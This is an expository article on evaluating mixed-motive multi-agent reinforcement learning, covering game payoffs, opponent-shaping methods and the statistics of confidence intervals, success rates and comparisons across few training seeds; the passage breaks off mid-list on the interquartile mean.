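# Evaluating mixed-motive multi-agent reinforcement learning: few training runs, win rates, and frozen or learning opponents

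## Mixed-motive games, learning opponents and what one training run produces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the return, which is the total or average reward the agent collects over a specified period of play. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

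In a mixed-motive game, also called a general-sum game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Progress is harder to measure than in chess, where a stronger player wins more. A high return may come from cooperating or from exploiting a weak partner, and it depends on who the partner is and whether the partner is still learning. Each training run also yields only one result, and chance affects that result at many points.

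### The games

Most of the experiments use a few two-player games in which each player has two actions and both choose simultaneously. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff for the player who picks the row, and the second is for the player who picks the column.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case. These are the payoffs that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used:

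| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting pays one point more whatever the other player does, yet both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Researchers mostly study the iterated version, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that constant defection is still the only equilibrium when the last round is known, but open-ended repetition adds others, some fully cooperative. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain such cooperation.

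For Chicken and Stag Hunt, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give these payoffs:

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The cooperative action is swerving in Chicken and hunting stag in Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two reasons to defect. Greed is a reason when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating with one, and fear is a reason when mutual defection gives a higher reward than being the lone cooperator. Only greed applies in Chicken, only fear in Stag Hunt, and both in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken and Stag Hunt each have two equilibria in which the players do not randomise, so two training runs of the same method can converge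 to different equilibria.

Matching Pennies is not a mixed-motive game. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and researchers include it as a contrast:

| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time and their average return is zero. A player can therefore get a positive return only at the opponent's expense.

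Coin Game adapts the Prisoner's Dilemma to a small grid, usually three cells by three with edges that wrap around. A red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour also deducts 2 points from that player. Two players who each take only their own colour earn a point per coin, while two who take every coin they can average zero. Cooperation is a pattern of movement rather than a single action. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* that the game is a weak test of memory, because the current board often reveals that someone has just defected, so an agent can react to defection without remembering anything.

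Scores from different papers are not comparable, because the papers use different payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Leibo and colleagues, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1 and defecting against a cooperator 4, so an average of 1 per round means constant defection. With the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, no player can average 1. Rescaling does not fix this, because the extra point for defecting against a cooperator equals the whole benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection in Foerster's table and half of it in Leibo's. Payoffs in Chicken vary more. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, set the payoff for a crash at −100 and for mutual swerving at 0, so one crash in a hundred rounds lowers the average by 1 point. With the Chicken payoffs above, it lowers the average by 0.03. Coin Game results also differ in their units. Khan and colleagues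 report reward per episode, whereas Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, report reward per step.

### Naive learners

A naive learner improves its own return while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Write V₁ for agent 1's expected return, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters. After each match, agent 1 makes the update

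θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction of change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. The formula holds θ₂ constant even when agent 2 is about to change it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Foerster and colleagues, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p in every round and agent 2 with probability q, neither reacting to the past. Agent 1's expected payoff per round is then V₁ = 2q − p − 2. Agent 2's cooperation raises this payoff by 2 and agent 1's own cooperation lowers it by 1, but agent 1 controls only p. The slope in p is −1 whatever q is, so agent 1 cooperates less after every update. The same holds for agent 2, so both end up always defecting, with a payoff of −2 each per round.

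Giving policies memory can make cooperation worthwhile, but usually doesn't. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability a after agent 1 has cooperated and b after agent 1 has defected. Over a long game the slope in p becomes 2(a − b) − 1, so cooperating raises agent 1's reward only if a exceeds b by more than one half. Lu and colleagues draw each starting probability by passing a standard normal random number through an S-shaped function, which produces a gap that large only about one time in twenty. Most pairs therefore start on a slope towards defection. When Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners with exact gradients, the average reward at the end was −1.98 per round. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that two small language models trained as naive learners also converged to mutual defection.

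### Two families of shaping methods

Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour or updates so as to steer how another agent learns, and an agent trained to do this is a shaper. The older family of methods differentiates through the opponent's next update. Its founding example is LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced. A LOLA agent does not maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). It maximises its return after an anticipated naive step by the opponent, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂. To a first approximation the update is

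θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first two terms are the same as the naive learner's. The third term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's parameters change by how much agent 1 can alter the direction of that change.

The same toy game illustrates the third term. Agent 1 now reacts to agent 2, cooperating with probability a if agent 2 cooperates and b if it defects, while agent 2 cooperates with probability q regardless of what agent 1 does. The slope of agent 2's payoff in q is now 2(a − b) − 1. Raising a or lowering b makes cooperation more attractive to agent 2, and agent 1 benefits when q rises. The correction therefore pushes a up and b down, towards tit-for-tat, while the naive gradient pushes both down. Which effect is larger depends partly on η, the assumed size of the opponent's step. If agent 1 could not react, the slope would always be −1 and the correction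 would be zero.

LOLA needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them, and its second derivatives are noisy when the agent has to estimate them from sampled play. It looks only one step ahead and assumes the opponent is a naive learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call LOLA inconsistent against any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent.

The second family trains the shaper over whole lifetimes of a learning opponent. A lifetime is a series of matches over which an agent keeps learning before it is reset; some authors call it a "trial" or "meta-episode". In M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, an outer policy selects the policy the agent plays in the next match, and the opponent updates after every match. The outer policy is trained to maximize the return summed over the lifetime, so it can learn to accept a lower return in match 3 for a higher one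 in match 60. The method needs no derivative of the opponent's learning rule. Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS in SHAPER, a single recurrent network whose internal memory persists from match to match within a lifetime. The network can therefore respond both to the opponent's last moves and to gradual changes in its play. The network's parameters change only when the lifetime ends.

Later work builds on this second family. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted it to language models by writing a running tally of past outcomes into the prompt. Lee and colleagues trained a network to output the update rule itself, then used that rule to train a new policy from the policy's own experience.

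### Four ways to test a pair

Once training has produced an agent, a researcher still has to decide who goes on learning during the test.

| Tested agent | Opponent | Question |
|---|---|---|
| learns | learns | Where do these two learning processes end up together? |
| frozen | learns | Can the finished agent steer a learner? |
| learns | frozen | How well can the agent adapt to, or exploit, one given policy? |
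| frozen | frozen | How do two finished policies fare against each other? |

An example of the first arrangement is two naive learners training together, both updating as they play. Khan and colleagues use the second when they fix a trained shaper and set it against newly initialised naive learners. Lee and colleagues use the third during training, when their agent meets opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Garcia Segura and colleagues use the fourth when each trained pair plays 100 games. Khan and colleagues also use the fourth in cross-play, where shapers that were not trained together meet without further parameter updates.

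A frozen policy has fixed parameters, but its behavior can still change. SHAPER, for example, can use its memory to change how it plays from match to match while its parameters stay fixed. In Lee and colleagues' method, the network that produces the updates is frozen at test time, while the policy it updates keeps changing. A description of a test should therefore state which parameters stay fixed and when the memory resets.

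### From a seed to a score

The training seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run. In a SHAPER-style run, the seed starts a random number generator, whose first draws set the shaper's initial parameters. The program then creates an opponent with a random initial policy. During a match, both agents sample their actions from their policies, and in Coin Game the program also places players and coins at random. The opponent then updates its parameters. If it estimates its gradient from sampled play, the random events of that match affect the update and therefore the next match.

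After the last match of the lifetime, the training algorithm updates the shaper, often by trying random perturbations of its parameters, and a new opponent replaces the old one. In simple matrix games, researchers can remove some of this noise by calculating returns exactly from the two policies, but the random starting points remain.

A training run gives only one independent result, however much play it involves. When Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS on matrix games, a single seed took 1,024 updates of 4,096 lifetimes each, about 4.2 million lifetimes. Their evaluation then played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches of 20 rounds for each pair of training seeds, or 128,000 rounds. Averaging over that many rounds removes most of the chance variation from individual actions and the opponents' starting policies, but not the variation from training, because the same trained shaper plays in all 128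 lifetimes. Lee and colleagues had five seeds for most trained methods and three for SHAPER.

Khan and colleagues report Coin Game means over 100 seeds, but they describe testing fixed shapers against new opponents, which suggests that the seeds correspond to 100 opponents rather than 100 separate training runs.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the scores of n independent runs and x̄ their mean. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around the mean:

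s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

The standard error is the estimated uncertainty of the mean itself:

SE = s / √n

A confidence interval is a range built by a rule that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. The usual 95% interval for a mean is

x̄ ± t × SE

where t comes from Student's t distribution and grows as n shrinks: about 2.01 for 50 runs, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three.

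Foerster and colleagues report a mean of −1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.34 over 50 runs for pairs of LOLA agents that learned from sampled play. This gives a standard error of 0.05 and a confidence interval of −1.17 ± 0.10. Five runs with the same spread would give a standard error of 0.15 and an interval of ± 0.42, nearly half the distance between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

The number after a "±", or the shaded band around a curve, can be a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval. Foerster and colleagues use standard deviations for the iterated games, standard errors for Coin Game and 95% intervals for their tournament. With 100 results, a standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so a reader who mistakes one for the other misjudges the precision by a factor of ten.

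In some games the mean is also the wrong summary. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on Chicken, and each pair settled in one of two equilibria. They ran ten seeds for this game instead of their usual five, to estimate the share of runs that reached each equilibrium. When the outcome of interest is something like mutual cooperation, the share of runs that reach it is the success rate.

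## What the standard error of a few training runs can and cannot show

Papers that report a mean over a few training runs usually show a band around it of either one standard error or 1.96 standard errors, the latter labelled as a 95% confidence interval. With many runs, these bands cover the true mean about 68% and 95% of the time, but with three or five runs they cover it less often, even when the results are exactly normally distributed. Results in mixed-motive games are often not normally distributed, because different runs of the same method can settle in different equilibria.

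### Small samples from a normal distribution

The multiplier 1.96 would be right if the researcher knew σ, the true standard deviation across training runs. In practice the researcher has only s, an estimate from the same few runs. Write μ for the true mean. The ratio

t = (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

follows Student's t distribution, which produces large values more often than the normal distribution does. A band of c standard errors covers μ whenever t lies between −c and c. For three runs the probability of that is c/√(2 + c²), which gives 58% for c = 1 and 81% for c = 1.96.

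| Training runs | ±1 standard error covers | ±1.96 standard errors covers | Multiplier for true 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 81% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 2.26 |
| 50 | 68% | 94% | 2.01 |

The correct 95% interval uses the t multiplier, which makes it 2.2 times as wide as the 1.96 band with three runs and 1.4 times as wide with five. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) still gives the narrower 1.96 s/√n as the half-width of a 95% interval, in a passage that also notes that small numbers of seeds are common. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend the t multiplier for results that look roughly normal in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They also describe a band of one standard error from ten runs as a 50% interval, but the correct figure is 66%.

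Coverage falls short because s is often much too small. With three runs, s²/σ² follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so s is less than half of σ with probability 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22%. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, simulated five runs and found that s was 6% too low on average, and 40% too low at one standard deviation below that average. A narrow band from a few runs may therefore mean only that those runs happened to give similar results. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from 20.

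The bootstrap does not solve the problem. It draws new samples from the observed results with replacement, computes the mean of each, and takes the middle 95% of those means as the interval. With three runs, the chance that all three draws pick the lowest result is 1/27, or 3.7%. That exceeds the 2.5% the method cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. If the distribution is symmetric, all three results fall on the same side of the true mean one time in four, so the "95%" interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for most comparisons but warn that it needs more runs than the t interval. Colas and colleagues advise against it with fewer than 20 runs.

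### Runs that settle in different equilibria

The t multiplier corrects for a poorly estimated standard deviation, but it still relies on results that cluster around their mean. The baseline results of Garcia Segura and colleagues do not. In their version of Chicken, players get 2 each if both swerve and −5 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. They trained ten pairs of naive learners, and each player averaged 2.00 ± 0.58.

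In both equilibria that the runs reached, one player always swerves and the other always goes straight, so a player's return in any run was about 3 or about 1. A mean of 2.00 over ten runs corresponds to five of each. Mutual swerving also gives each player 2, so ten runs of mutual swerving would have the same mean as these ten unequal runs. The average gap between the two players' returns would distinguish them, since it is 0 for mutual swerving and 2 for the unequal runs.

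The ± needs recomputing as well. With five results of 3 and five of 1, every result lies 1 away from the mean. Then

s = √(10/9) = 1.05, SE = 1.05/√10 = 0.33, and the 95% half-width is 2.26 × 0.33 = 0.75.

The paper's table labels 0.58 a 95% confidence interval and the text calls it a standard deviation, but it is neither. Computing the standard deviation with n instead of n − 1 in the denominator gives 1, and dividing that by √10 and multiplying by 1.83 gives 0.58. The multiplier 1.83 is for a two-sided 90% interval. The likely cause is a one-sided 95% multiplier in a two-sided formula.

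Garcia Segura and colleagues use the same Stag Hunt payoffs as Leibo and colleagues, with 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. Nine of their ten naive pairs ended up hunting hare and one stag, for a mean of 1.30. They report ± 0.52, which the same calculation reproduces. The ordinary 95% t interval is 1.30 ± 0.68, or 0.62 to 1.98. If every run finishes at 1 or 4, the mean cannot be below 1, so the lower end of this interval is impossible.

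In another Chicken experiment in the paper, one naive learner also received a summary of earlier play in the episode. It averaged 2.60 ± 0.76 over five seeds, a mean that comes from four runs near 3 and one near 1. The corrected 95% t interval runs from 1.49 to 3.71, so its upper end is above the game's maximum payoff of 3.

A more serious error occurs when the rarer outcome does not appear at all. Suppose 10% of naive pairs would reach the stag equilibrium. The probability that five runs include none is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The researcher would then get 1.00 in every run and report 1.00 ± 0.00, while the true mean is 1.30. Even a correctly computed 95% t interval covers the true mean only 41% of the time, because it has zero width in the other 59%. When the two outcomes are equally likely, as they may be in Chicken, all five runs agree only one time in sixteen, and the t interval covers the true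 mean in 94% of experiments. The t interval therefore fails mainly when one outcome is so rare that a few runs are likely to miss it.

Single-agent learning has the same problem. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of runs performed very badly. A set of ten runs has no such failure about 60% of the time, and a set without one overestimates the mean and underestimates the spread. In that task, about 20 runs were enough to show the spread, and 30 were enough to estimate the mean accurately.

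Medians and trimmed means have the same problem. The median of the ten Chicken results is 2, which again matches no run. In Stag Hunt, the median is 1, and so is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results. Neither reflects the one run that reached the better equilibrium. Patterson and colleagues similarly object to using the interquartile mean in single environments because it can hide failures that readers need to know about.

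A standard error also describes only the mean, but a reader may want to know what result another training run would give. For that, Patterson and colleagues use a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of all possible runs with a stated confidence. If nothing is known about the shape of the distribution, it takes at least 46 runs for the range from the lowest to the highest result to contain 90% of possible runs with 95% confidence. With few runs, printing every result takes little space and is more informative than any interval.

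### Exact intervals for success rates

The binomial distribution gives the uncertainty of a success rate without assuming a normal shape. Suppose k of n runs succeed. The exact 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) excludes any true success rate p at which the probability of k or more successes, or of k or fewer, is below 2.5%. When all n runs succeed, the lower limit solves pⁿ = 0.025, which for five runs gives 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48. Five successes in five runs are therefore compatible with a method that fails in slightly more than half of its training runs.

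| Training runs | If all succeed, the true rate is at least | If none succeed, the true rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% |

In the Chicken baseline, a given player came out ahead in five of ten runs, which gives an interval of 19% to 81% for the chance of that outcome. In the Stag Hunt baseline, one of ten runs reached the stag equilibrium, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 45%. The mean return is 1 + 3p, where p is the share of runs that reach the stag equilibrium, so the interval for the mean return is 1.01 to 2.34. The t interval of 0.62 to 1.98 was too low at both ends.

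Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied the same problem for language-model benchmarks, where each answer is either right or wrong. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies treating the mean of many independent results as normally distributed. They simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true accuracy and counted how often each type of interval contained it. Intervals based on the theorem and bootstrap intervals both contained the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Both types shrink to zero width when the answers are all right or all wrong. The same mathematics applies if training runs replace questions, but three to ten runs is near the bottom of the range they tested.

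Bowyer and colleagues prefer two alternatives to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from p instead of from the data. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updating on the results. For five successes in five runs, the lower limit is 57% with Wilson's method, 54% with the Bayesian one and 48% with the exact interval. All three allow for a failure rate above 40%, so using any of them matters more than which one is chosen.

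They also discuss the objection that normal-theory intervals work when their assumptions hold. They answer that nobody can easily tell in advance how many results are enough, and that the alternatives are as simple to compute and no worse in large samples. Another objection is that Bayesian intervals depend on the starting assumption. They found that the uniform starting assumption generally did no worse than the normal-theory interval, even when the true accuracies were mostly high or mostly low.

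Some reinforcement learning papers already report outcomes this way. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) train 50 seeds per method and give Wilson intervals for the share of seeds that reach an outcome. When all 50 seeds reach the outcome, the interval is 92.9% to 100%.

### Comparing two methods

Most claims compare a new method with a baseline, and the uncertainty of both enters the comparison. The standard error of the difference between two means is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, each method needs about

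n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. A 5-point gain then needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99, as the formula predicts. The spread of 0.34 that Foerster and colleagues found between pairs of LOLA agents gives a similar picture. Detecting a difference of 0.2 per round would take 46 runs of each method.

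A permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If two methods produce the same distribution of results, the labels "new" and "baseline" are interchangeable. The p-value is the share of all possible label assignments that give a difference at least as large as the one observed. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to split the six results. The most extreme split and its mirror image account for two of them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold however large the gap between the methods.

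The smallest p-value a two-sided rank test can give is 2/70, or 0.029, with four runs of each method, and 2/252, or 0.008, with five. Lee and colleagues had five runs for most of their methods but three for SHAPER, so a rank test comparing SHAPER with one of those methods cannot give a p-value below 2/56, or 0.036.

These limits matter more when a paper compares methods in many games. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so that the chance of any false positive stays below 5%. With seven comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.0071. With five runs per method, no game can then show a significant difference, even if every run of the new method beats every run of the baseline.

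A t-test can produce a much smaller p-value from three runs against three, but only by assuming that the results are normally distributed, and three results are too few to check this. Five runs per group can also mislead. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs on a simulated running task and obtained p = 0.031, even though both groups came from the same algorithm.

Two-valued outcomes lose further information, because many results tie. Fisher's exact test is the permutation test for this case. If one method succeeds in five of five runs and the other in one of five, p is 0.048. If the other succeeds in two of five, p rises to 0.17. Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained a shaper, which obtained the better Chicken outcome in five of five runs, against five of ten for a naive learner (p = 0.10). In Stag Hunt, the shaper reached the stag equilibrium in five of five runs, against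 one of ten for the naive learner (p = 0.002). The same number of runs supports a claim in Stag Hunt but not in Chicken, because the naive learner rarely succeeds in Stag Hunt but succeeds half the time in Chicken.

### Counting tests as training runs

Testing a finished agent is usually far cheaper than training one, so it is tempting to increase the sample size by adding tests. Suppose a researcher trains R shapers, tests each against m newly initialised opponents, and plays E episodes with each opponent. The score of shaper i against opponent j in episode k can be written as

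yᵢⱼₖ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

where aᵢ is the luck of the training run, bᵢⱼ the luck of the opponent's starting policy and eᵢⱼₖ the luck of the episode. Call their variances σ_T², σ_O² and σ_E². The overall mean averages R independent values of a, Rm values of b and RmE values of e. The variance of an average is the variance of one value divided by the number of values, and the variances of independent terms add up:

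Var(ȳ) = σ_T²/R + σ_O²/(Rm) + σ_E²/(RmE)

More episodes shrink only the last term, and more opponents shrink the last two. Only more training runs shrink the first.

With five training runs, 20 opponents per run, σ_T² = σ_O² = 1, and enough episodes to ignore the last term, the true variance of the mean is 1/5 + 1/100 = 0.21, so its standard error is 0.46. Treating the 100 scores as independent gives a variance of 2/100 and a standard error of 0.14, about a third of the true one. A nominal 95% interval based on that smaller standard error covers the true mean roughly 45% of the time. Adding opponents barely helps, since even infinitely many would lower the true standard error only from 0.46 to 0.45. Ten training runs with ten opponents each also require 100 tests, but they lower the true standard error to 0.33.

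Survey statisticians express the same point as a design effect. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between training runs, here 0.5. Treating the tests as independent understates the standard error by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which is √10.5, or 3.24, in this example. With 128 tests per run, the number of lifetimes that Lee and colleagues played for each pairing, the factor would be 8.

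*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this arithmetic on language-model benchmarks, where several questions often come from one template. A template corresponds to a training run, and its questions correspond to the opponents. A score based on 100 questions from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. With ten questions from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were almost equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates the nominal 95% interval covered the true score 51% of the time.

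The remedy is to average each training run's tests into one number and treat the R averages as the data, using the t multiplier for R runs. The spread of these averages already includes the noise from opponents and episodes, so that noise needs no separate correction. *When Do Options Help?* (2026), a study of agents that learn reusable sequences of actions, averages within each seed before resampling seeds. It also computes the final policies' returns exactly, so its intervals reflect only variation between training seeds.

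Resampling whole training runs does not make up for having too few of them. In Qiu's data, resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with ten templates. In a second benchmark, built from software repositories, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one. Testing a single trained shaper on a thousand opponents has the same problem, because the results contain no information about σ_T². Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier experiments and widening the interval accordingly, which worked well on these benchmarks for average accuracy on single attempts. But ρ can differ between models, and it may differ as much between shaping methods.

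If a training run costs C_T and a test opponent C_O, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses

m = √[ (C_T/C_O) × (σ_O²/σ_T²) ]

opponents per run. With equal variances and training runs that cost 400 times as much as a test, that is 20 opponents. The design with five runs and 20 opponents may thus be a sensible use of the money, provided that the analysis counts five results.

The formula also holds only if each shaper meets its own opponents. If all R shapers face the same m opponents, they share an error from the choice of opponents. This error has variance of order σ_O²/m, and more training runs do not reduce it. In the extreme case, all runs share one starting policy for the opponent, and the spread between seeds cannot be used to estimate how much that policy matters.

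### When every run agrees

A few runs are enough to support some claims when the effect is large and all runs agree. With five runs per method, a t-test at the 5% level detects a difference of two standard deviations about four times in five. With three runs per method, the difference has to be about three standard deviations for the same detection rate. Some differences in this field are larger still. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Garcia Segura and colleagues, naive learners averaged 1.00 and the shaper 3.96, with almost no variation between seeds. If all five runs of one method score higher than all five of another, a rank test gives p = 0.008 without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, and more runs would hardly change the conclusion that the two procedures produce different results in that setting.

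A comparison based on a few runs can easily miss a moderate effect. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of one algorithm whose means differed by slightly more than one standard deviation. With five runs each, a test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size. With ten runs each, the chance fell to 19%. Whether an effect is large depends on the spread between runs, which five runs estimate poorly.

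Agreement between runs is also weak evidence about rare outcomes, and it holds only for the conditions that all the runs shared. In the Chicken experiment with the additional summary, for example, Garcia Segura and colleagues used a language model that chooses an action by printing a letter, and the choice of letters affects how often an untrained model picks each action. When both players used the letters S and G, the player with the summary went straight while the opponent swerved in 40% of the first rounds, and four of five runs ended with that player ahead. When the researchers gave the opponent the letters N and M instead, the player with the summary swerved while the opponent went straight in 46% of the first rounds, and all five runs ended with that player behind, at 1.00 ± 0.00. This perfect agreement reflected a starting condition that the five seeds did not vary. The researchers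 concluded that the starting policies had caused the apparent advantage.

Tuning can also make runs agree. With default settings, Garcia Segura and colleagues saw training converge to very different outcomes from seed to seed, so they lowered the shaper's learning rate and, in some games, limited the size of its updates. Such tuning is ordinary practice, but the resulting spread between runs describes the method only at those settings and in that game. Someone who applies the method to a new game without repeating the tuning should expect more variation.

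The number of runs needed therefore depends on the claim. One run is enough to show that a shaper can exploit a naive learner at all. Five runs per method can show that a shaper does better than a baseline under the conditions tested, if the two methods' results are clearly separated. To show that a method succeeds in at least 90% of training runs, a researcher needs 36 successes in a row for the two-sided interval, or 29 if only the lower limit matters.

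## Studies that resampled or surveyed reinforcement learning experiments

The error rates calculated so far for three or five runs come mostly from theory, but several research groups have measured such errors on real training runs. They train a method many more times than an ordinary paper would, treat the full set of results as the truth, draw small samples from it, and count how often these samples lead to a wrong conclusion. Much current advice on seed counts goes back to four papers published between 2018 and 2024, all about single agents.

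### Drawing small samples from many runs

Colas and colleagues measured false positives with 42 runs of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, on a simulated running task. They drew two separate groups of N runs, tested for a difference between them, and repeated this many times for each N from 2 to 21. Every significant difference was a false positive, because all the runs came from the same algorithm. With five runs per group and a nominal rate of 5%, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave slightly more than 5%. Colas and colleagues suspect the excess arose because the 42 results seemed to form two clusters.

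They also showed that a small pilot study can lead researchers to plan too few runs for a larger one. By their calculation, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations with 80% probability takes 17 runs per method. If a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, the same calculation gives only seven runs, which would detect the difference less than half the time. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs. The 10% false-positive rate comes from one algorithm on one task, so it may differ for other algorithms or tasks.

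Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran a broader study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, in which they trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Authors commonly averaged each game's score over the runs and reported the median of the 26 averages.

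With few runs, that median was both noisy and biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, while SPR's average lead over a competing algorithm was only 0.08. Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a known percentage. It took 25 runs per game for the median to show a 25% improvement reliably, and 100 runs to show a 10% improvement. Even when they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%.

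Agarwal and colleagues also found an error that more seeds would not have corrected. Some papers reported the best score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. A published comparison had favoured the algorithm CURL over its rival DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the rule CURL's developers had used, its result rose far above the one published for CURL.

They recommend the stratified bootstrap for estimating uncertainty. This method resamples runs separately within each game, computes one summary across all games, and repeats this many times. They tested it by drawing 10,000 small samples from 200 runs of DER. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three, partly because resampling n runs gives a variance for each game's mean that is, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance. Adding games does not correct this.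 For an overall mean, three runs per game give intervals about √(2/3), or 0.82, times the correct width. Even with very many games, these intervals cover the true mean about 89% of the time, compared with 94% for ten runs per game.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set a much higher minimum, concluding that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small environments about 334,000 times per combination, more than 37 million runs in all. From these they drew 1,000 datasets at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination. For each dataset they computed a bootstrap interval for every algorithm's overall score, and they required all eight intervals to contain the true scores at once. The paper also gives lower minimums, of 10 or 50 seeds, for some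 ways of weighting the environments and scaling the scores.

The two studies addressed different questions, which probably explains much of the gap between ten runs and 100. Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval at a time for one algorithm. Jordan and colleagues needed eight intervals to all hold at once, so they divided the 5% error rate by 8 × 14 = 112, which leaves 0.045% per interval. With 10,000 bootstrap samples, about two lie beyond each end of such an interval, and a few training runs contain almost no information about tails that extreme. Neither run count applies directly to a comparison of two methods in a single matrix game.

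Jordan and colleagues' result on rankings is easier to apply. When the leading algorithms performed similarly, identifying the best one could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per environment. They advise researchers to rely less on rankings and to add controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. For a shaping method, such an experiment could test whether the shaper's behaviour turns a naive learner's gradient towards cooperation, which may take fewer runs than ranking five methods.

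### The interquartile mean on a clustered sample

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean. To compute it:

1. Pool the scores from all runs and all games.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
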